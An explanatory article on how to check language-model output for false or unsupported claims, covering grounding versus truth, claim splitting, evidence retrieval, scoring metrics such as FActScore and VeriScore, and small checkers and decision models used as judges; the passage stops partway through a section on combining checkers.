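# Detecting false output from language models: checks against sources, citations, and test questions with known answers

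## What a model's answer can be checked against

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and write reports. Some of what they write is false, and the wording rarely shows it, because they state wrong dates in the same tone as right ones. To find out whether an answer is correct, a reader has to compare it with something outside the answer, which can be a document, evidence from a new search, or an answer that someone established before asking the question. The choice of comparison affects what the check can show.

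Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its replies, to make it more likely to follow instructions. When a user types a question, the model gives every possible next word a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process does not include looking up facts. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the output is a plausible continuation, not a verified record. Errors in the training text carry over into the output, and the model has no information about events after the text's cutoff date.

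In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that the first stage of training unavoidably produces errors about facts that lack repeated support in the training text, even if every sentence in that text is correct. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from that stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and got three different wrong answers. A reliable human assistant would have abstained, by admitting to not knowing or asking for context, but none of the chatbots did.

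Many products now add retrieval, a search step that gives the model documents before it answers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) compare answering with retrieval to open-book work and answering without it to closed-book work. If someone asks what year the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model without retrieval produces a year that sounds right. With retrieval, the software first finds the case in a legal database and gives the model the record along with the question.

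When a model answers from search results, the search may bring back the wrong page, or the model may misreport the right one. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, has an example from AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. In response to a question about what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview linked to the hall's website, which lists Ma among its inductees, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

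### Supported and true

People use the word "hallucination" for both false and unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is asked where Sherlock Holmes lives and is given a passage placing him at 221B Baker Street. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general questions might call it correct. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know which kind of error it counts.

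Each check applies to a claim, which is a single statement that one can judge on its own. The source is the document or passage one compares it with. A claim is supported, or grounded, if a reader could conclude it from the source alone, and true if it matches the facts. Because a source can be wrong or incomplete, a supported claim may be false and an unsupported one may be true.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple test for whether a source supports a claim. The claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it once "According to the source" is added in front. It need not repeat the source's wording. If a page gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968, it supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never gives his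 age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of the test, and they think the quality of the source should be measured separately.

An invented case shows how the two properties come apart. A town's visitor leaflet reads: "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1962. It is 84 metres long and has no steps." The leaflet has the year wrong, because the bridge opened in 1964. Ruth Calder designed it, which the leaflet does not mention. Four claims from a model's answer about the bridge might then fall out like this:

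| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the leaflet** | "The bridge is 84 metres long." | "The bridge opened in 1962." (The leaflet is wrong.) |
| **Not supported by the leaflet** | "Ruth Calder designed the bridge." (The leaflet names no designer.) | "The bridge has steps at both ends." (The leaflet rules this out.) |

A claim can lack support because the source does not mention it, as with Calder, or because the source contradicts it, as with the steps. A contradicted claim can still be true. If the model had written that the bridge opened in 1964, it would have been right, but a check against the leaflet would have marked the claim down as a contradiction.

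False claims that a source supports also occur in practice. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself in first place. A day later, according to the Miami Herald, Google ranked Germain first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and cited the victory, which his post did contain.

Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from LexisNexis's legal research tool that linked to a real case, one that no court had overturned. The answer relied on that case's account of an abortion-law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older decision that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found the standard in the linked case.

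### Three kinds of check

The narrowest check tests whether a supplied document supports a given claim. A model or program that does this is called a checker. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a public ranking of checkers, defines the task as giving a claim a yes-or-no label based on a set of documents. The task is manageable because the checker needs only the claim and the documents to decide. The check can identify the sentence where a summary departs from its original, but it cannot show that the original is right. Even a perfect checker given the leaflet would accept 1962, because that is the year in the leaflet. The check also misses omissions. Every claim in a summary of a lease can be supported even if the summary leaves out the clause that lets the landlord end the lease early.

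Often no document has been supplied, or the document itself is in doubt, so the checker has to search for passages relevant to the claim and compare the claim with them. Researchers call this fact verification. In the footbridge example, finding the council's minutes from 1964 would show that the leaflet is wrong. But a search may return the hot-dog page, or it may return nothing, which doesn't make the claim false. A search still shows only whether the evidence the checker found supports the claim. How reliably this indicates whether the claim is true depends on how good the evidence is and whether it is independent of the answer.

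It is easy to check an answer against sources that are not independent of it. In *Wyvern*, Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches the web, writes an illustrated report and then tests its own claims one at a time. It compares each claim with summaries of the pages cited for it, and goes to the full text if the claim looks unsupported. This is a sensible way to catch statements that the pages do not support, but it can miss mistakes in the pages themselves, because the report and the check use the same ones.

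A known-answer set is a collection of questions, each with one reference answer fixed before the model is asked. OpenAI's SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions. Since models reply in free prose, another language model, called a judge, usually grades each answer as a whole. The grades give the rates at which the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or abstained, and other models can be tested on the same questions. These rates can't establish whether the answer a user is reading is correct, because the user's question is probably not in the set. The reference answer also usually covers only the point asked. If a model correctly dates the opening of a museum but adds a false sentence about the founder, the reference answer can't be used to check that sentence.

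A judge that requires the reference to support every claim will fail a correct answer for adding anything to the reference, even if the addition is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They asked three small models the same 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled the 900 answers, counting an answer as a hallucination only if it contained a contradiction or a false specific claim. Seven judges then marked the same answers under different instructions.

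When told to judge faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the roughly 500 answers that the annotator had passed. When told to judge factual correctness, it wrongly flagged only 76, but the number of bad answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 wrongly flagged answers to 54. The effect of the criterion therefore depends on how a particular judge interprets its instructions, and using a stronger model doesn't guarantee accurate judgments. Valjakka and colleagues advise stating which criterion a test uses and trying the judge on a small human-labelled sample first.

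Checking the same answers for both accuracy and support shows how often correct answers lack full support from their sources. Oumi, a startup that offers tools for building checkers, did this for The New York Times. Its software entered SimpleQA questions into Google. A judge compared each AI Overview with the reference answer, and a checker compared each sentence with the excerpts that the overview linked to. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. The Miami Herald reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between October and February, after Google moved to a newer model, while the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%.

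Full support is a strict standard, since one unsupported claim is enough to fail a long overview. The links supported 67% of individual claims. The checker was also given only the linked excerpts, so a fact stated elsewhere on the same page would have counted as unsupported. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Errors in the reference answers could change the 91% figure but not the 67% figure, which doesn't use those answers. The objection that the questions are unlike real searches applies to both figures.

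None of these checks measures what people do with an answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, a state of mind, from reliance, the behaviour of acting on an answer or adopting it. Someone short of time may act on an answer they half doubt. Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer, as when a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole. Researchers can observe reliance case by case, by recording whether people take or reject advice, whereas *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broader impression of the system. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

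### Choosing a check

The right check for an answer depends first on how the request is worded. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) opens with the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the user asks who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct. If the user asks who holds it today, the old name is faithful to the passage but out of date, and a newer name may be correct even though the passage doesn't support it.

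A summary of a contract should be checked against that contract. Magesh and colleagues, who scored legal research answers against the facts, note that for contract analysis and summaries it matters more whether the output matches the input. A remark about what contracts of this type usually contain may be true, but it is an error in the summary if this contract doesn't contain it. A checker can compare the summary's claims with the contract, but somebody still has to read the contract to find what the summary left out.

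A research answer with citations needs two checks. The reader first opens each cited page to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The reader then looks elsewhere for evidence on the most important claims, preferably from a source that did not copy the cited one. In specialist fields, the first check may need an expert, because a page can contain the right words and still be the wrong authority. Magesh and colleagues, for example, counted a citation as bad if the case came from the wrong jurisdiction, even where its text matched the answer. If an answer has no citations, the reader can only do the second check.

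Someone choosing between two models can put the same known-answer questions to both and count abstentions separately from errors. The test should resemble the job, so if staff will use the model with web search, it should be on during the test. If the job is summarising, both models should summarise the same documents for a checker to mark, rather than answer questions from memory. The ranking can depend on the task. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores the use of supplied documents separately from world knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the documents but much lower on questions from memory.

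## Splitting an answer into claims and finding evidence for each

A long answer usually mixes correct and incorrect statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use to a reader. Even a single sentence is often too much to judge at once. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had annotators break biographies written by ChatGPT into individual facts. The sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Most checking systems therefore split an answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and then decide whether the evidence supports it.

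### From a sentence to a list of claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Ruth Calder, the fictional designer of the Mill Lane footbridge, and the answer begins: "Ruth Calder joined Marlshire County Council as an engineer in 1959. She designed the graceful Mill Lane footbridge, which opened three years later and was then the longest footbridge in the county without steps." The only error in the second sentence is the opening date, which was 1964, not 1962. The claim about the bridge's length is true. Marlshire already had a longer footbridge, but it had steps.

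A program, usually a language model with written instructions and a few worked examples, first splits the second sentence:

- She designed the Mill Lane footbridge.
- The Mill Lane footbridge is graceful.
- It opened three years later.
- It was then the longest footbridge in the county without steps.

A reader can't check "It opened three years later" without knowing what opened and which event it followed. The program therefore rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. The date claim becomes "The Mill Lane footbridge opened in 1962", and "she" becomes "Ruth Calder". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets two conditions for a good rewrite. A reader must be able to understand the claim on its own, and it must mean the same as it did in the answer. If the program replaces "then" with "in 1962" in the last claim,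 the wrong year appears in two claims and one mistake counts twice. "When it opened, the Mill Lane footbridge was the longest footbridge without steps in Marlshire" avoids this.

The program needs the surrounding text to rewrite a claim. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the model each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after.

The program then drops claims that evidence cannot settle, such as the one that uses "graceful", which is an opinion. Song and colleagues keep only claims that describe a single event or state, along with the details of time and place that identify it, and they ignore advice, opinions and fiction. The number of claims left depends on the kind of text. They extracted about 2.3 checkable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 when it wrote stories.

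### Searching and choosing passages

Three claims about the bridge remain: who designed it, when it opened, and whether it was the longest of its type. The simplest way to search is to use each claim as the query. Song and colleagues do this with Google and keep up to ten results, each with a title, a link and the short extract Google displays. For the opening date, the results might include the visitor leaflet with the wrong year, a walking website that copied it, and the council's minutes with the right one. One page may be enough to confirm the designer. Checking the claim about length requires this bridge's length and a list of the county's other footbridges that shows which have steps.

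A program that searches a fixed collection instead of the web can rank passages by the words they share with the claim. It can also rank them by comparing numerical representations of meaning, which can match a passage that uses different words. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) combines both rankings. Its system takes up to 40 candidate passages, uses a small model to score each one against the claim, and passes at most eight to the model that gives the verdict.

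Their example of a hard search is the claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. Checking it takes three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a French city. The passage about Alder shares only the name of the country with the claim, so one search may miss it. A program that has read the other two can run a second search for the country Alder is in. The limit of eight still applies, so a new passage can push out one that the verdict needs.

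### Splits that are too coarse or too fine

If the program leaves the sentence about Calder whole, the search will return good evidence for the designer and the length, and a checker may accept the sentence without catching the wrong year. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this error repeatedly among its misclassified claims, where the model treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on partial evidence. A stricter checker would reject the sentence, but the reader still wouldn't know which part was wrong.

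Splitting too finely causes the opposite problem. Suppose the program divides the claim about length into "The Mill Lane footbridge was the longest footbridge in Marlshire" and "The Mill Lane footbridge has no steps". The first is false because of the longer footbridge with steps, but the chatbot never claimed it. The split removed the "no steps" condition from the claim about length, so even a checker that makes no mistakes will mark down a true statement.

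Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. Evidence for the victory and for the reputation doesn't show that one strengthened the other. They also found that an older method split a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. One fact about the museum then affects the score several times.

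There is no agreed size for a claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison of splitting methods in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three systems established this way of scoring long answers. Min and colleagues published FActScore in 2023. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), and Song and colleagues published VeriScore. In the formulas below, T is the number of claims in an answer, S is the number the evidence supports, and K is the number of supported claims a complete answer should contain.

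| | Claims it checks | Where it looks | Score for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every statement in a biography | Wikipedia | Precision, P = S / T |
| SAFE | Every statement relevant to the question | Google Search | F1@K, with K based on the length people prefer |
| VeriScore | Checkable statements only | Google Search | F1@K, with K the median number of claims in all models' answers to that type of question |

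F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), where R = S / K, capped at 1. It equals 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if the evidence supports no claims. It stays low if either precision or recall is low.

Min and colleagues used biographies because they consist mostly of specific, checkable facts, and chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human checkers scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searches the web, at 71.5%. The scores leave out answers in which the model abstained. Precision fell for less well-known people and for facts later in an answer. Because human checking cost $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also built automatic versions. For each of the three products, the best version came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single version was best for all three.

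FActScore doesn't replace pronouns, which matters less when every claim concerns the same person. SAFE was meant to cover other topics. According to Song and colleagues, it reused FActScore's splitting instructions, then added a step to rewrite vague references and another to remove irrelevant claims, but the removal step also discarded claims worth checking. VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in one step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. But Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its removal step to save money, and that step might have deleted some of the trivial claims that the raters disliked.

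### Why a precision score rewards short answers

A model can raise its precision by leaving out anything it might get wrong. The effect is easy to see with three invented answers to the same question, taking K as 20:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and safe | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Full | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Very long | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

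Precision ranks the short answer first, although it has only a sixth as many supported claims as the full answer. Adding recall puts the full answer ahead of the short one. But recall stops rising once an answer has 20 supported claims, so the full answer and the very long one get the same combined score, even though the very long one has 12 unsupported claims and the full one has 6.

Precision does not measure how many supported facts an answer contains. Min and colleagues estimated that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of about 40%. But Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's 46, so an average Alpaca biography had roughly 7 supported facts and an average Vicuna biography had 18. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku's precision of 92.8% was the highest of the models tested on LongFact, the question set released with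 SAFE. However, when full recall required 64 supported facts (K = 64), its F1 was 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five methods meant to make it more factual. One method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision, at 0.374 compared with 0.351 for the original model, but its F1@K was about 0.04 compared with 0.37.

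The recall term depends heavily on K. When Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies from the original model with values of K from different groups of models, its F1 was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. Researchers also set K differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, while VeriScore uses the median number of all extracted claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids K by reporting precision alongside the number of supported claims, which is easier to interpret.

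Counting supported claims also doesn't show whether the claims are relevant. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of the retrained models wrote that it had no information, then described garden designers in general, and almost all its claims had support. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting irrelevant claims, the precision of methods that produced long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Those drops are upper limits, because the model that filtered the claims also removed some relevant ones.

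The alternative is to start from the facts that an answer should contain. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have a model rate each fact for relevance and for how central it is to the topic. Recall is the share of those facts that the answer covers, and a weighted version counts important facts more. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% of the facts on LongFact but only 7.2% on LongForm, a set of prompts written from web documents. This method can detect omissions that F1@K cannot, such as Min and colleagues' example of a biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession. But it can't detect a missing fact if the retrieved documents also leave it out.

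### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Splitting an answer shows where an error is, but it doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that how a system splits claims affects its results, and that the gains from splitting vary between checkers.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found a likely reason. They split 399 complicated claims posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The researchers then asked a model, Qwen3-14B, to judge the whole claims and measured its performance with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives true and false claims equal weight.

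The model scored 0.564 when given whole claims and all the evidence. Splitting the claims and giving the model each part with its own evidence and human label raised the score to 0.627. Repeating all the evidence after every part, still with the labels, gave 0.587. Much of the benefit came from the human labels, which supplied the answer for each part. Without them, matched evidence gave only 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection with neither labels nor matched evidence, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

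*CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised accuracy on all five of its test sets, by 25.8 percentage points on SciFact, which contains complex scientific claims, and by 0.2 on FEVER, where most claims already state a single fact. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the paper gives two rules for combining the verdicts on the parts. One takes the majority verdict, and the other rejects the whole claim if the evidence refutes any part. Under the majority rule, the sentence about Calder would pass despite its wrong date, because two of its three checkable claims are true.

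Together, these results support splitting sentences that contain several facts and searching separately for evidence on each claim, but they give little reason to split a sentence that makes only one claim.

### When the search returns nothing

Searches often fail to settle a claim. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left the other 42% unsettled. For example, an extensive search found nothing for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore counts both unsettled and contradicted claims as unsupported.

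Amatya and colleagues tested how reliable these labels are. Two of them independently checked 300 claims that VeriScore had marked. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A rejected claim therefore needs further checking before someone deletes it.

Sometimes evidence for a claim exists, but the checker looks in the wrong place. In Min and colleagues' study, annotators rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because Arbore's Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the Wikipedia article on each person, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

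*FactAlign* (2024) found that replacing Google with Wikipedia as the source of evidence in SAFE made very little difference, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two counts of supported claims. A high correlation doesn't rule out a large drop in the count, because two counts can rise and fall together while one is always lower. Scores based on different collections of evidence are not comparable unless someone has checked how changing the collection affects them.

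Pavlíček and colleagues separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They checked 293 claims twice with the same 9-billion-parameter model. The first time, the system searched small collections built from the evidence that human annotators had chosen, and one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The second time, it searched full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Programs that planned follow-up searches did not restore the lost accuracy.

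More searching would not have fixed every error. Even with the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and for 33 of them it had already selected passages containing the complete evidence. The researchers could tell only because they had saved those passages. They had also used the same claims while developing the system, so the exact figures may not hold for new claims.

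### When the search returns the same error

The search for the footbridge's opening date returned two pages that give 1962, the leaflet and the walking website. The website copied the leaflet, so the two pages are only one piece of evidence. A checker that counts agreeing pages will accept the wrong date.

A web search for a false claim often finds pages that repeat it. *Semi-automated Fact-checking in Portuguese* (2025) searched for known false claims and found pages that refuted them, pages that spread them, and academic works that discussed them as examples of fake news. All of these may contain the same words, so a program that only matches text can't distinguish a page that makes a claim from one that debunks it. *Attacks by Content* (2025) adds that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together, and recommends searching earlier fact-checks because the same false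 claims tend to recur.

Another precaution is to search better sources first. The system in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) starts with trusted archives for the subject, such as medical or legal databases, and searches the open web only if those fail. If neither provides enough support, it returns an apology instead of an answer. Its weakness is that it skips the search when the model gives its first answer a high enough confidence score, so an error with a high score may go unchecked.

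*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes an instruction that users can add to a research request. It tells the program to accept an important claim only if a primary or directly relevant source supports it, or if several reliable sources support it independently and don't appear to repeat the same unsupported claim. Under this rule, the council's minutes from 1964 outweigh any number of pages that took the footbridge's date from the leaflet.

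## Deciding whether a source supports a claim

Given a claim and a passage, some checkers decide only whether the passage supports the claim. Others also distinguish a passage that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't settle it. Most produce a number between 0 and 1 and accept the claim if the number is above a threshold, often 0.5.

Suppose the search has found the council's minutes for 1964, with this passage on one page: "The chairman opened the Mill Lane footbridge on 9 May. He thanked the senior engineer for her design." The passage contradicts the claim that the bridge opened in 1962. It supports the claim that Ruth Calder designed the bridge only if another page shows that she was the senior engineer. A checker needs to judge both claims correctly, and the second is harder.

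### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model labels pairs of short texts according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It learns from pairs that people have labelled. To check a claim, a program gives the model the source passage as the first text and the claim as the second. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists FactCC (2020) and SummaC (2022), which use entailment, among the forerunners of today's checkers. Each text in a training pair is usually only a sentence or two long, so these models are better at comparing one sentence with another than at combining facts from different parts of a document.

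QAFactEval (2022) checks a claim by comparing its details with answers taken from the source. A program of this kind picks a detail in the claim, such as "1962", and writes a question that the detail answers, such as "When did the Mill Lane footbridge open?" A model then answers the question from the source passage, here the minutes. Its answer is 1964, so the claim fails, and the reader can see which detail is wrong. But a badly worded question can get a wrong answer from a correct passage, and the program can't find an error in a detail it never asks about.

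### Training a small checker on synthetic errors

Large language models can also decide whether a source supports a claim by following written instructions, but a long answer may contain dozens of claims, and each needs at least one call to the model. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) used GPT-4 to write training examples for a much smaller model, which then checked claims without GPT-4. Most small checkers since have used this approach.

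MiniCheck's training examples come from two procedures, one of which starts with a claim and produces documents. GPT-4 splits the claim into facts and writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. For the fact that Ruth Calder designed the Mill Lane footbridge, the sentences might be "The council's senior engineer designed the Mill Lane footbridge" and "Ruth Calder was then the council's senior engineer". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences to make a supported example, and writes it again without one of the sentences to make an unsupported example.

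The other procedure generates claims from a real document. GPT-4 summarises a passage in one sentence, which becomes the claim. The program deletes the passage's sentences one at a time and checks after each deletion whether the remaining text still supports every fact in the claim. If two sentences make the same point, deleting one of them leaves the example in the supported group.

An unsupported example made this way is a hard negative, meaning it closely resembles a supported one. A checker could reject a document about a different bridge just because few of the words match. But the document without Calder's job title still describes the footbridge, the council and the engineer, and it may mention Calder elsewhere. To label both versions correctly, the model has to learn to check for the missing connection.

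In an example from an early version of MiniCheck's software page, Tang and colleagues use a document saying that students have gathered in a school library to study for their final exams. The checker returns a probability of 0.98 for the claim that the students are preparing for an examination and 0.007 for the claim that they are on vacation. According to the page, the training set had 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

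Small checkers are useful where documents can't leave an organisation's own computers. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs one such checker, MiniCheck, for this reason. Its developers first tried MiniCheck on 120 responses that people had labelled. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful response scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. MiniCheck reached 0.95 on answers to questions, the task they needed it for, but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the two other types of text they tested.

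Other small checkers have done worse on difficult material. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports accuracies of 52.6% for HHEM-2.1-Open and 50.3% for AlignScore-large on FaithBench, a set of summaries with errors marked by people. Random guessing would give 50%. The advice to try a judge on a small labelled sample first therefore applies to small checkers too.

### Long documents

Small checkers can read only a limited amount of text at once. The usual solution is to cut the document into chunks of a few hundred words, preferably between sentences, score the claim against each one, and use the highest score for the whole document. This makes sense when the evidence is in one place, because one supporting passage is enough, and irrelevant chunks would lower an average.

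Keeping only the highest chunk score fails when the evidence is spread across chunks. Suppose page 3 of the minutes records Calder's appointment as senior engineer and page 40 records thanks to the senior engineer for designing the bridge. The claim that Calder designed the bridge might score 0.15 against the first chunk and 0.30 against the second. Because the highest score is only 0.30, the checker rejects the claim, although anyone who read both pages would accept it. Training on pairs of sentences doesn't help if the checker never receives both sentences together, and overlapping chunks help only when the sentences are close to each other. A better solution is to search the document for sentences relevant to the claim, put them in one passage and check the claim against that.

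Taking the highest score can also make a checker accept claims it should reject. If page 2 gives the bridge's opening year as 1962 and a correction on page 50 changes it to 1964, the claim that it opened in 1962 will still score highly against the chunk containing page 2, and the correction will have no effect. Long documents also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on 2% of chunks, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake across 20 chunks is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

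### Prompted models and decision models

A general-purpose language model can read much longer passages and needs no special training, only instructions. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) told GPT-6 Astra to use only the evidence supplied and to mark a claim as unsupported if any important part was missing, contradicted, exaggerated, or wrong about a number or date. Allowing the model more reasoning raised its score from 73.8% to 74.1% and its cost from $8.93 to $10.70 per thousand claims. But the researchers had told it not to write out its reasoning, so the extra reasoning might have helped more with a different prompt.

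In 2026 several companies released decision models, which don't write text. The first was TypeSafe's Jev. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) explains that a user sends it some material and one or more typed questions. The type sets the form of the answer, which can be yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale. The model returns probabilities for all the questions at once. To check the footbridge's opening date, a program would send the claim and the minutes, with "supported" and "not supported" as the possible answers. The model might return 0.03 for "supported" and 0.97 for "not supported", with no explanation.

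Checkers make two kinds of error, so comparing them takes two rates. The keep rate is the share of supported claims that a checker accepts, and the catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, gave five decision models and a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Sol, the same 2,675 responses with their sources. They asked for a verdict on each whole response, so the rates below count responses instead of claims:

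| | Keep rate | Catch rate | Balanced accuracy | Cost of all 2,675 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.2% | 94.1% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 85.6% | 79.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 96.8% | 68.5% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

The three have almost the same balanced accuracy but would behave very differently in use. Perplexity Decider rarely flags a good response, but it misses nearly a third of the bad ones. GPT-6 Sol misses about 6% of the bad responses and wrongly flags more than a quarter of the good ones. The other three decision models had balanced accuracies between 64% and 76%, so a cheap model that outputs a probability isn't necessarily a good checker.

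Using 495 labelled claims from LLM-AggreFact, Do Rosario and Atef found a similar difference. Jev and GPT-6 Astra were within a point of each other on balanced accuracy, and Jev cost 187 times less. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. The published counts imply that Astra also accepted fewer of the supported claims, about 73% compared with about 82% for Jev.

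Decision models do best when the text states the answer. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with 16 other judges. On tasks where the answer was in the text, Jev came within three points of GPT-6 for less than half a percent of the price. It fell behind when the judge had to work out the answer, as in mathematics, code and logic. A claim that repeats a date from the minutes is therefore an easy case, but a decision model may be a poor choice for checking that the footbridge cost twice as much as the bandstand, which requires some arithmetic.

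### Combining several checkers

Since checkers make different mistakes, combining them might help. Liu and colleagues describe a majority vote of three models, in which two weak models can outvote the strongest. They also describe arbitration, which calls two models, and a third only if the first two disagree. Arbitration always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of the same three and usually costs less.

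Having several models vote helps less when they share more errors. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five small models that were best at grading answers and tested all ten panels of three. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. Letting the models debate made the results worse. Grading answers is a different task from checking claims against a source, but in both, a vote can't correct an error that most of the models make.

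Instead of giving each checker one vote, a program can learn how much weight to give it. RAIM, a 2026 system by Onofri and Di Pietro, does this with ten freely downloadable judges of 4 to 9 billion parameters. It uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the judges' outputs into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

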